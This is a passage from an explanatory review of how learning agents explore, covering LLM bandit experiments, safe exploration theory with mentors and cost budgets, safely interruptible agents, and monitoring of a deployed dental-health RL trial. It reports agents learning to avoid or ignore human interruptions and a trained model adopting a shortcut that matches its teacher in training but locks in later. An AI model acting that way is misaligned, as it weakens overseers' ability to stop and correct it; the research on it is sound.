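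Given only the records, the model ended up choosing no better than at random. The formula helped, but the model did not apply it reliably. When given the calculated scores, it matched the UCB algorithm. A developer who can calculate such scores could let the algorithm choose and use the model for the work that follows. Choi and colleagues built a system of this kind for groups of agents that consult one another. In their tests, models asked to balance exploration and exploitation themselves often did worse than a random choice of partners.

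This works when the developer can list the options and score the results. For open-ended tasks, *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* describes using a small, separate "scout" network to explore, because it can try far more actions than a large model in the same time. The scout learns a simplified version of the task by ordinary reinforcement learning.

A less demanding remedy is to split one long run into several independent ones and keep the best result. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that splitting cannot improve on the best possible single run in their tasks, but it still improved the models' results. Replacing the history with a summary at regular intervals also improved them. Splitting helps because a model that has settled on a poor solution in one run may start somewhere else in the next.

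### DORA Explorer

Developers often try to increase variety by raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each token more random. Gurjar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B on the five-button problem with 500 rounds. At temperature 0, where the model always produces the most probable token, it had suffix failures in 18 of 20 runs and an average regret of 90, compared with 80 for pressing buttons at random. Raising the temperature to 1.5 removed the suffix failures and reduced regret to 35, but the model gave more invalid answers and still failed to use the best button consistently.

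Varying the tokens doesn't necessarily vary the actions, since two differently worded answers may press the same button. DORA Explorer works on complete actions:

1. The model lists several candidate actions together, which produces more variety than asking for one action many times.
2. The software discards actions it has already used in the same situation.
3. It scores the rest by how probable the model finds their tokens, with a penalty if some tokens are much less probable than others.
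4. It picks an action with probability proportional to e^(λ × score).

When λ is 0, all candidates are equally likely to be chosen, and when λ is large, the top-scoring one is nearly always chosen. In the button test, λ rose from 0 to 40 on a fixed schedule, which requires knowing the length of the period, as explore then commit does. Regret fell to 29, with no suffix failures. Thompson sampling had a regret of 26 and UCB had 18.

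Text adventure games are a harder test because the need to explore comes and goes, so the model decides at each step whether to explore and how strongly. On one set of cooking games, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 31% with the best ordinary prompt and 45% with DORA. The score of the much larger Llama-3.1 70B rose from 67% to 71%. In the same games, Llama-3.1 8B repeated an action in the same situation 185 times with DORA and more than 600 times with every other method. DORA did not consistently improve scores in the longest games, where all scores were below 6%. It also needs the probability of each token, which most companies do not release for their closed models.

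### Training models to explore

Developers can also train a model on many bandit problems so that it explores better on new ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways, with UCB as the teacher in two of them. One version imitated written UCB calculations. Another earned a reward each time it made the same choice as UCB and had to find its own way of doing so. They tested the results on 64 new problems with five options and 300 decisions each:

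| Agent | Decisions on the best option | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before bandit training | 63% | 0 of 64 |
| Qwen trained on UCB calculations | 81% | 4 of 64 |
| Qwen rewarded for matching UCB | 86% | 6 of 64 |
| UCB | 81% | 3 of 64 |
| Thompson sampling | 79% | 0 of 64 |
| Greedy | 72% | 16 of 64 |

The model with the best average also abandoned the best option more often than its teacher or its original version. Three extra failures in 64 runs could be chance, but the model's written reasoning points to a cause. For an option tried n times by decision t, the teacher's uncertainty bonus was

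0.5 × √(ln t / n)

The trained model nearly always used 0.5 × √(ln(n + 1) / n) instead. For an option tried three times, the teacher's bonus grows from 0.57 at decision 50 to 0.69 at decision 300, so the teacher eventually tries a neglected option again. The trained model's bonus stays at 0.34 until the model tries the option again, which it may never do.

Training favours this shortcut for two reasons. The training runs lasted only 50 decisions, so a permanent mistake lost little. Also, once UCB has enough evidence, it mostly picks the option with the best average, so a greedy model matches it most of the time. Over a longer deployment, losses from the runs stuck on a worse option could cancel the gain in average performance.

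Training on ordinary tasks can reduce exploration too. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measures the share of important places, objects and states that a model finds when it explores an environment without a task. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of them before it was trained to complete tasks and 18.8% afterwards.

### ARC-AGI-3

These failures seem inconsistent with the progress on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal from the effects of its actions. Its score takes into account how many actions it needs compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported at the test's launch that people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results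 that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A model can therefore learn a great deal from its own actions within one task.

Success there is compatible with failure on noisy bandits because the two tests need different kinds of inference. In a game with fixed rules, pressing a key and seeing a block move can rule out many theories at once, and a model that reasons well can then plan an informative next move. In the five-button problem, each press gives very little information. If a button works either 40% or 60% of the time, each press multiplies the odds in favour of the true rate by only about 1.08 on average, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 57 presses. The agent has no rule to discover and has to keep count over many repeated presses.

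Mistakes are also easier to notice in a game, because an agent with a wrong theory of the rules makes no progress and so has a reason to try something else. An agent stuck on a button that gives a reward 40% of the time keeps getting rewards, so it sees no sign of a mistake.

Noise can't fully explain the difference, since GPT-5 also explored too little in JafariRaviz and colleagues' noise-free tasks. The age of the models probably explains part of it. The newest model was GPT-5 in the delegation experiment and GPT-6.1 Sol in the laboratory experiment, so neither result shows how GPT-6.2 Astra would do on a noisy problem. The software around the model also matters. The adapted setup added almost 30 points on ARC-AGI-3, and a calculator eliminated lock-in for a small model choosing between two partners. A current agent that can write and run code could program UCB itself, provided it recognises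 the task as a bandit problem.

### Robots that adapt with fixed weights

Robots can also learn from their input. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory module to a pretrained vision-language-action model. The module receives the robot's recent observations, actions and rewards, and modifies the information the model uses to choose its next movement. Shi and colleagues train it on chronological records of other policies improving, so that it learns how behaviour should change after successes and failures. During deployment, all the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes.

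In one real-world test, a robot arm had to put a piece of fruit in a bowl or on a plate, and kept its memory across four attempts. The pretrained model alone succeeded in 21 of 45 runs. With the module, it succeeded in 19 of 45 on the first attempt and 28 of 45 on the fourth. EXPO-FT's robots did far better after minutes of practice, but on different tasks and with weight updates. The module also raised average success from 53% to 61% on six simulated tasks it had not trained on, about the same as a method that updates the weights by reinforcement learning.

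Another test shows directly that the robot uses its rewards. The instruction was to put a power adapter "into the plate", but there were two plates and only one earned a reward. Only the reward showed which plate was right, so the first attempt was a guess. Over 44 runs, the success rate rose steadily after the first attempt. A perfect learner would succeed every time from the second attempt on, because one result is enough to identify the plate.

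### Memory across tasks

Learning within a task is worth more if some of it carries over to the next. Benchmarks such as AGENTCL and Continual Learning Bench test memory over a series of tasks, but a rising score alone does not prove that memory is responsible, because later tasks may be easier. Shi and colleagues checked the role of memory in simulations by varying what was kept between attempts. When they erased the memory before each attempt, success stayed near zero. When they kept only the record of the first attempt, success rose once and then levelled off. When they kept the full, growing record, success continued to rise. Loading that record into a new run of the same task with different starting positions raised initial success from about 55% to 70% in one task and from 65% to 85% in another.

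Researchers disagree about whether such records can replace weight updates. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues for long contexts on the grounds that models already learn more and more within a session. If an employee needs six months to become productive, a large enough context window might hold those six months. Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted in Transformer, expects scaling up existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Unlike added text, weight updates can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites old skills.

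Current context windows are small for an agent that works for six months. Two million tokens are about 25 novels, or a fifth of a novel per working day for everything the agent reads, writes and tries. *The next big breakthrough* argues that a record that keeps growing with every user and task cannot scale, and that compressing experience into weights helps a learner to generalise. It also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that models can get worse when given longer contexts than they were trained on. So even if a window could hold six months of work, the model might not be able to use all of it.

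In Mirtaheri and colleagues' comparison, the record did better than weight updates, but only for sequences of a few dozen tasks, far fewer than an employee handles in six months.

Some designs combine the two approaches. Low-rank adaptation trains a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model, which according to Transformer works for small changes but not for a complete change of subject. Google's Titans design keeps the main model frozen but adds a small memory network that updates its weights whenever something surprising happens. A model with this kind of memory could keep learning beyond its context window, but clearing its input would not be enough to restore its original behaviour.

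## Preventing irreparable harm while the agent is still learning

A wrong choice can put a learning agent in a trap, a state with lasting low reward that the agent cannot leave. For example, a reminder app can annoy its user so much that the user deletes it. An agent that enters a trap early keeps losing reward until the deployment period ends, however much it has learned.

### A choice that no learner can be sure of

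*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a simple case with two possible environments. In the first, action A earns a reward of 1 at every step, but taking action B even once moves the agent to a state where it earns 0 forever. The second is identical except that A and B are exchanged. An agent that might be in either environment has no evidence before its first choice, and the wrong choice traps it permanently. If it picks A with probability p, it enters the trap with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, so in that environment the agent expects to lose at least about half of the available reward.

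Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). In a bandit problem, an equally ignorant agent would try both options and lose the difference between their rewards once. Here it can't try both, so a better learning rule or a longer deployment period makes no difference. The agent needs information about the danger from a source other than its own trials.

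### Surviving a thousand exploratory steps

Most real dangers are much less likely than one in two, but small risks add up. Suppose each exploratory step has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of surviving n such steps is 0.999ⁿ:

| Exploratory steps | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |

An agent that explores in 10% of its decisions makes 1,000 exploratory decisions in every 10,000. Making 10,000 decisions takes about 14 months at one an hour and about 17 minutes at ten a second.

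To have a 95% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, the agent would need a risk of disaster of at most about one in 19,500 per step. It can't establish by trial that the risk is this low, because doing so with 95% confidence would take about 58,000 steps without a disaster.

Sharing exploration among many copies changes who bears the risk. If 100 robots each take 1,000 exploratory steps, about 63 of them are lost on average. If they pool their data and take ten steps each, they still get 1,000 results but lose only about one robot. A manufacturer might accept that loss, but a hospital could not accept losing a patient in the same way.

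In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure success by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. On this measure, the usual goal of shrinking the average loss per decision is too weak. If the risk at step t is 1/(t + 1), the average risk falls towards zero, yet the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is only about 0.1%. If the risk is 1/(t + 1)², the chance of survival never falls below one half. They therefore want the total risk the agent adds, compared with a competent supervisor, to approach zero as the deployment period gets longer.

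### Asymptotic optimality

An agent meant for almost any environment can't count on the assumptions behind ordinary regret bounds, so theorists have looked for a weaker standard. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, consider all environments whose responses a computer program could generate. At each step they compare two values, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. V* is the discounted future reward of the best possible policy, starting from the agent's current position, and V is that of the agent's own policy. They define two versions of optimality, which must hold in every environment considered:

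- Strong asymptotic optimality: the shortfall V* − V approaches zero.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: the average of V* − V over all steps so far approaches zero.

The weak version allows serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a shrinking share of the time.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent can meet the strong version. Suppose "up" earns 1/2 and "down" earns 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. In another environment, choosing "down" enough times in a row after that point unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent has the same experience in both environments, so it never unlocks the reward, and its shortfall stays at 1/4 or more. A deterministic agent that is a computer program can't meet even the weak version, because an environment could run a copy of the program and reward only the actions it doesn't choose.

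An agent can avoid the first result by acting randomly. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe an agent, Inq, that is strongly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon is bounded. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. It can keep exploring for long stretches while the probability of these stretches, and therefore the expected loss of reward from them, shrinks towards zero.

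Both versions compare the agent with the best policy available from its current situation. Once the agent is in a trap, no policy can do better, so its shortfall is zero and it counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter point this out and regard it as hard to avoid in environments with irreversible mistakes.

### Why thorough exploration ends in destruction

Cohen, Catt and Hutter, who designed Inq, later proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation.

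Suppose a robot often passes an open stairwell, and driving forward there for three steps has a 10% chance of destroying it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the robot drives forward at the stairs a few times and then never again.
2. Its experience also fits another possible world, in which one more attempt would lead to the maximum reward forever.
3. In that world, the robot keeps passing up a value of 1 while earning less, so its shortfall never approaches zero.
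4. Because the robot's guarantee covers that world too, it must try again. The same reasoning applies after every further attempt, so it tries infinitely often.
5. The chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.5% after 50 attempts and approaches zero.

The robot survives only if opportunities to be destroyed stop recurring, for example because someone has fenced off the stairs. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents, except that these opportunities may keep recurring with a frequency that falls towards zero.

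Step 3 depends on Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven assumption, that no course of action in the real environment leads to almost the maximum reward forever. If there were such a course, an agent that found it could stop exploring.

### How far the theorem applies to real systems

The No Heaven assumption is realistic for most deployed agents. The reminder app's user walks on at most 60% of days, so the app's value never gets near 1. Destruction also realistically stays possible for a robot on an ordinary street or an app that its user can delete.

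The required guarantee is much less realistic because it covers every computable environment, including absurd ones in which a robot's fiftieth fall down the stairs earns it reward forever. Rather than ask for this guarantee, engineers assume that falling is always bad, and a robot with that assumption built in has no reason to test it. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against making asymptotic optimality in all environments a design goal, but it doesn't show that every learning robot will destroy itself.

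The theorem also doesn't specify when disaster will occur. Suppose an agent explores at decision t with probability 1/t, and each exploratory step has a 0.1% chance of disaster. In 10,000 decisions, it explores about ten times and has a 99% chance of surviving. Its chance of survival does approach zero, but takes roughly 10³⁰⁰ decisions to fall to one half. But an agent on this schedule hardly learns anything, as with the three-wording app.

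"Incapacitated" can also be misleading. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated, even though it can't destroy itself. A factory robot may lose nothing useful by being kept in a cage. The word fits better for an agent meant to act freely in the world, because removing every means of destruction would also remove most of what it can do.

### Recoverable errors and resets

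Much of the theory avoids traps by assuming that the agent can reach every state from every other state, which makes every mistake temporary. This assumption is harmless when it is true, as for a heating controller that can rewarm a room after leaving it too cold for an hour. When it is false, the usual methods are dangerous because they rely on trying everything. For example, Kosoy notes that Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration eventually enters every trap it encounters.

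Other results assume that the agent restarts regularly from a good state, as in the episodic regret bounds of Zhang and colleagues. A simulator can do this easily. In the real world, a reset takes time and restores only what a person can put back, so it can return a dropped plug to its place but doesn't repair a burnt-out motor. Kosoy gives spacecraft and surgery as cases where simulation may miss important details and real mistakes are too serious to repeat.

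### A known constraint or safe policy

If the designers know exactly which actions are dangerous, they can block them and let the agent explore the rest freely. For example, a cleaning robot could have a rule against bringing a wet mop within half a metre of an outlet. But the designers have to think of every danger in advance, and a rule about outlets wouldn't keep the mop away from an extension lead on the floor.

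A known safe policy requires less. The designers need one way of acting that is safe, even if it earns little, and the agent can learn which departures from it are safe too. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do this with a method called SOOPER. The agent receives costs for dangerous events as well as rewards, and must keep its expected discounted cost in each episode within a budget d. Keeping costs separate stops it from making up for a crash with extra reward, which would be a form of reward hacking. Before each action, SOOPER checks whether

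cost so far + pessimistic estimate of later cost < d

The second term is calculated as if the agent takes the proposed action and the safe policy takes over afterwards. It includes a penalty for uncertainty about the action's effects. If the sum reaches the budget, the safe policy acts instead.

Suppose the budget is 1 and a robot has used 0.6. The pessimistic estimate of later cost is 0.3 for a slow turn, so the robot may make it. The estimate for a fast turn is 0.5, which would exceed the budget, so the safe policy takes over. As the robot collects data, the uncertainty penalty shrinks. Once the estimate for the fast turn falls to 0.35, the robot may make that turn too.

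The robot also practises in a learned model of its environment. A practice run ends whenever the safe policy would have taken over, and the robot then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have collected. It therefore learns routes that collect more reward without using up the budget. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method stays within the budget in every episode and approaches the best policy that does so. The method did better than the alternatives on both safety and reward in simulated benchmarks, and they also tested it on real hardware.

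The guarantee requires a safe starting policy, known bounds on how sharply the effects of actions can change, and a return to a fresh starting state after each episode. A limit on expected harm also permits some disasters. If a crash counts as 1 unit of harm and the limit is 0.001 units per episode, the limit allows a 0.1% chance of a crash in each episode. Over 1,000 episodes, the chance of at least one crash could be as high as 63%. Designers therefore have to set a limit for the whole deployment period and divide it by the number of episodes to get the limit for each one.

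### Caution without supervision

An agent can also avoid danger by deciding that further exploration isn't worth the risk. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each possible environment, updates these as it learns, and chooses whatever maximises expected reward. It stops testing an option once a gain is too unlikely to justify the loss. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a single failure at step 100 is enough to make the agent stop testing.

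In a dangerous environment, it can be sensible for an agent to give up exploring, though it may then miss something much better. How cautious the agent is also depends entirely on its starting probabilities and its rewards. Suppose a safe action earns 0.5 per step, and an untried one leads either to 1 per step forever or to a trap that earns 0. If the agent gives the good outcome a probability of 60%, it will try the new action despite the 40% chance of the trap, because the expected reward is 0.6 per step. If the trap earns −30 per step, the agent will try the action only if it gives the good outcome a probability above 98.4%. Such an agent is safe only if someone has given disasters a low enough reward and a realistic probability.

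Abstaining is a simpler form of caution. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that either does nothing, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy that works in familiar situations. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that the reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. Suppose a delivery robot earns 0.6 on a dry floor and L is 2. At a wetness of 0.2, acting earns at least 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2, which is better than doing nothing. At a wetness of 5, the robot could lose as much as 9.4.

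Liaw and Plaut's agent acts only if a situation falls within a trusted region around familiar ones and past results don't show that acting is harmful. Otherwise, it abstains. The region is larger for longer deployment periods, because a larger mistake is tolerable over a longer period. If situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, average regret approaches zero, but slowly when situations have many features. If every situation is far from familiar ones, no method can guarantee that average regret approaches zero, since the agent learns nothing by abstaining and can't safely try acting. Abstaining must also be safe, as it is when a delivery robot stops on a pavement but not when a car stops in the fast lane of a motorway.

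### Asking a mentor

A mentor is a person or trusted system that can choose an action when the agent is unsure. In Kosoy's two mirror-image environments, the agent only has to let the mentor act once. If the mentor chooses A, the agent knows that B leads to the trap.

Kosoy turns this idea into a general method for environments with a finite number of states. The agent has N hypotheses, each describing the environment and how the mentor behaves in it. At regular intervals, it picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It drops hypotheses that become very improbable, and takes an action only if the mentor might take it under all the remaining hypotheses. Otherwise, it asks the mentor to act.

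The mentor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have at least a small chance of taking the best action. It can otherwise be mediocre, because the agent can learn which of the mentor's safe actions is best. With an effective horizon of h = 1/(1 − γ) steps, Kosoy proves that total regret grows no faster than h^(3/4) and the number of questions grows roughly as h^(1/4). Ignoring other factors, this gives a regret of 1,000 and 10 questions for a horizon of 10,000 steps, and a regret of one million and 100 questions for 100 million steps. The other factors can be large. The regret bound also grows with N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. This is 32 for ten hypotheses, so the bound only becomes informative at horizons much longer than 10,000 steps. The designers must also set the method's parameters in advance for a particular discount factor.

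Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative called Mentee, which can in principle handle any computable environment. It leaves all exploration to a mentor, and asks the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, while its chance of asking approaches zero. The researchers tested a version in a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps that each gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. In 20 simulations, Mentee asked in about 6.7% of steps and earned more on average than the mentor. It also earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but it can still enter a trap when it acts on a mistaken belief.

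### Learning from similar situations

Kosoy's agent can rely on seeing the same states again, but a robot in a city will probably never see exactly the same scene twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in general, an agent that can't rely on repeated states and asks its mentor for help in only a shrinking share of decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. They also show that an agent can avoid this if it could learn to predict the mentor's choices in an ordinary problem without catastrophes.

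Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend this positive result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with irreversible mistakes, no resets and infinitely many states. Their agent learns to predict the mentor's action, then looks for an earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it finds one close enough to the current one, it acts alone; otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random times to improve its predictions.

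The method relies on an assumption called local generalization:

|result of the mentor's action here − result of the action the mentor chose there| ≤ L × distance between the two situations

If a doctor has chosen a treatment for a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same treatment should be nearly as good for a similar spot of 3.1 mm. This assumption would fail if the risk jumped at 3 mm and the agent measured distance by size alone. A better measure would treat the two spots as very different. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must always be able to tell how far a new situation is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is a major unsolved problem.

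With n numbers describing each situation, they prove that both regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

over T decisions. This is slower than T itself, so the shares of reward lost and of decisions needing help both approach zero. Regret here is measured against the mentor, starting from the same position and acting alone, so an agent that enters a trap gets no credit for doing its best there. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors:

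| Numbers describing a situation | Growth rate | Share of decisions with a question, T = 1 million | Decisions until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^0.75 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | T^0.83 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | T^0.95 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | T^0.995 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

The rate is so weak because the agent has to ask about every region of the space of situations. If "close enough" means within a tenth of the range, there are about ten regions on a line, 100 in a square and ten billion in ten dimensions. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so for a robot that treats each pixel separately, the theorem guarantees almost nothing within any realistic deployment period. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of recorded examples could remove much of the need to ask. Describing situations by only a few features would also help, if those included the ones that matter for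 safety.

Even the best case can require a lot of supervision. At ten decisions a second, a robot makes a million decisions in 28 hours. With one number per situation, the 3% in the table means the robot asks a question roughly every three seconds.

### When people interrupt the agent

A person who sees a robot heading for danger may step in without being asked. In robot training, such corrections can also speed up learning. But an agent may learn the wrong lesson from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) give an example in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. A robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch more important ones from outside, which earns it more reward. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in. These interruptions make going outside seem less rewarding, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers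 wanted it to fetch boxes.

Their solution begins with how the software records an interruption. It temporarily forces a different action on the agent, such as "return empty-handed", and records that action as the one the agent took. The lost reward then counts against returning, and the estimate for carrying a box stays correct. Whether the estimate for going outside also stays correct depends on the learning method. Sarsa is a method similar to Q-learning with a different target for each update:

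Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Suppose sorting earns 0.6 per step. A trip takes two steps, with a reward of 0 for going out and 2 for carrying a box in. The discount factor is 0.9, and on half of the trips a person makes the robot return with nothing. The two methods eventually reach these values for a robot that is inside:

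| Action | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Go outside | 9.47 | 5.76 |
| Sort boxes | 9.13 | 6.00 |

Q-learning calculates the value of going outside as if the robot will then carry a box, so going out still gets a higher value than sorting. Sarsa's estimate includes the times the robot is forced back inside, so sorting gets the higher value. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by calculating Sarsa's target from an action chosen by the robot's own policy instead of the forced one. If the software recorded each interruption as a failed attempt to carry a box, Q-learning would also eventually give sorting the higher value.

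"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning and a corrected version of Sarsa still learn the best uninterrupted policy, provided that interruptions allow enough exploration. The agent may at first have to ignore some requests to interrupt, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. This is a serious drawback if the first request is the one that matters. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover environments with traps, where interruptions are most needed. The paper leaves open whether methods that adjust the policy directly, such as policy gradients, can have the same property.

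An agent that ignores interruptions doesn't learn to avoid the actions that cause them. The Q-learning robot keeps going out in the rain, and someone has to keep carrying it back. With those interruptions, its trips are worth only 4.7, less than the 6 it would get from sorting. If rain would ruin the robot and the reward doesn't include this, the robot will never learn it from being rescued. Designers who want the agent to learn from a rescue have to include the danger in the reward or cost function.

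### Choosing safeguards

The choice depends first on whether someone can undo the worst likely outcome, and then on who can supervise the agent and how quickly it acts:

| Worst likely outcome | Available help | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A small loss of reward | none needed | ordinary exploration |
| Damage that someone can repair | a person who can reset and repair | exploration with resets, counting each repair as lost reward |
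| Irreparable harm, few decisions | a person available for each decision | approval of every unfamiliar action |
| Irreparable harm, many decisions | a person available now and then | questions in unfamiliar situations, with a safe action while waiting |
| Irreparable harm | no person, but a known safe policy | the safe policy, with departures limited by a cost budget |
| Irreparable harm | neither | no exploration in service |

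An event can be irreparable for one party but not for another. If a user deletes a reminder app, that copy cannot recover, but a developer with 100,000 users can learn from the deletion and change the other copies. With a medical device, later patients may benefit from what the developer learns, but the harm to the first patient remains.

Designers can then calculate how many exploratory steps the agent can take. If they accept a 1% chance of disaster over the whole deployment period, and each step has a 0.1% risk, the agent can take ten. The standard test to distinguish an 80% success rate from a 50% one needs about 36 tries of the new option. The agent therefore can't safely learn even this large difference on its own, and a longer deployment period doesn't help, because the limit is on total risk. The designers need to lower the risk per step to about 0.03%, get most of the evidence from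 a simulator or a mentor, or keep the option they already know.

Slow agents are the easiest to supervise. A person can approve an app's two daily reminders in a minute, but can't approve ten robot movements a second. For a fast agent, the person can approve a whole plan or a region of the workspace in advance, and software can enforce those limits between approvals. An emergency stop is worth having in every case, but it works only if the person notices the danger in time.

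## Testing whether a deployed agent has learned

An agent that explores safely can still reach the end of its deployment period without learning anything useful. Its designers can't measure its regret, so they usually look at its rewards, whether its policy is still changing and which option it favours, but all of these can mislead.

### Why the usual signs are weak

Suppose again that a user walks on 60% of occasions with a reminder and 40% without one. The app sends reminders half the time during its first 70 decisions, learns that they work, and sends one every time during its last 70. The expected success rate rises from 50% to 60%, but the standard error of the difference is about 8 percentage points, so there is about a 13% chance that the observed success rate will be no higher in the second half than in the first. If the user is also tiring of the programme and becomes 10 percentage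 points less likely to walk in the second half, the expected success rate stays at 50%. A flat success rate is therefore consistent with an agent that has learned, one that is stuck, or one that had nothing to learn.

A stable policy is weak evidence that an agent has learned, because an agent that strongly favours one option collects few results for the others. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) points out that once Thompson sampling gives an option a 95% chance of being the best, it picks another option only about once in 20 decisions. At that rate, the app would test its other option about seven times in 70 days. The convergence test in the pricing studies has the same limitation.

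An agent can also come to favour one option when both are equally good. *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Kalvit and Zeevi, 2021) reports a simulation of 10,000 choices between two options with identical success rates, repeated 20,000 times. UCB1 usually split its choices about equally. Thompson sampling could end up with almost any split, including nearly all its choices on one option. Early luck makes the agent choose one option more often, and because the options are equally good, later results give it no reason to switch back.

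The agent's choices also distort the recorded averages. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and the agent tries it a second time only if the first try succeeds. The recorded average is then 0 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so its expected value is 0.375 instead of 0.5. As with the greedy app, the agent doesn't retry the option after an early failure, so later successes can't offset it. Kalvit and Zeevi's simulations suggest that ordinary significance tests on data from Thompson sampling can mislead even with very large samples.

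Medical statisticians face this problem in trials that assign more patients to whichever treatment is doing better. In simulations based on a breast cancer trial, *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* (2025) found that shifting assignments more aggressively identified the best sequence of treatments more often, but the resulting confidence intervals tended to miss the true value too often. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (2026) reviews 36 studies, of which 23 adjusted their final analysis for the adaptive design, 12 relied on properties of the design itself, and one used a conventional analysis.

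### What a proper comparison needs

To judge whether an agent has learned a real difference between its options, designers need to know what the same algorithm would have produced if there had been no difference. They also need a randomly chosen group of users who get the same app with a fixed policy, so they can judge whether the learning helped anyone. Comparing the same users before and after can't replace that group, because seasons and fatigue also change behaviour. The no-difference and fixed-policy comparisons both rely on a log of the state, action, reward and action probability for every decision.

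### The Oralytics trial

Oralytics is a phone app that sends prompts to encourage people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well, while an electric toothbrush records how they brush. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its first trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. A software fault made seven patients' data unusable, leaving 72 for analysis. Each person took part for 70 days, and the algorithm decided twice a day whether to send a prompt, which gives 140 decisions per person and 10,080 across the 72 patients.

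The algorithm was a contextual bandit method. Its reward combined brushing quality, measured in seconds, with an estimate of how a prompt affects later behaviour, so it could take some account of people tiring of prompts. It predicted the advantage of sending a prompt with a linear model:

advantage = b₀ + b₁ × evening + b₂ × recent brushing + b₃ × recent prompts + b₄ × app opened yesterday

The algorithm kept a normal distribution over the five coefficients. It sent each prompt with roughly the probability that the advantage was positive, using a smoothed form of Thompson sampling that makes the results easier to replicate. Every Sunday it updated the distribution with the data from all participants so far, and every morning it used the latest version to schedule prompts.

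The researchers also set three fallback rules in advance, so that nobody would have to improvise changes during the trial:

- If a phone could not fetch a new schedule, the app used the last one it had stored. Each schedule covered 70 days for this reason.
- If the system could not build a schedule, it sent each prompt with a probability of 0.5.
- If data were missing or malformed, the system stored them but left them out of the update.

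All three rules came into use. The algorithm's server went down twice, affecting 23 people on one occasion and 24 on the other.

A test of learning has to identify the decisions made under such rules, because those decisions don't reflect the current policy. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes another fault early in the trial. The software that passed schedules to the phones did not wait long enough to collect them all, so some participants received blank ones. Anyone who looked only at the phones' records might have concluded that the algorithm had learned not to prompt those people.

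### Rerunning the trial without an effect

Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, developed a resampling test for HeartSteps, a trial of walking suggestions with 91 users. For some users, the predicted advantage of a suggestion stayed above zero almost from the start. Ghosh and colleagues wanted to know how often this would happen if suggestions had no effect. Trella and colleagues applied the method to Oralytics as follows:

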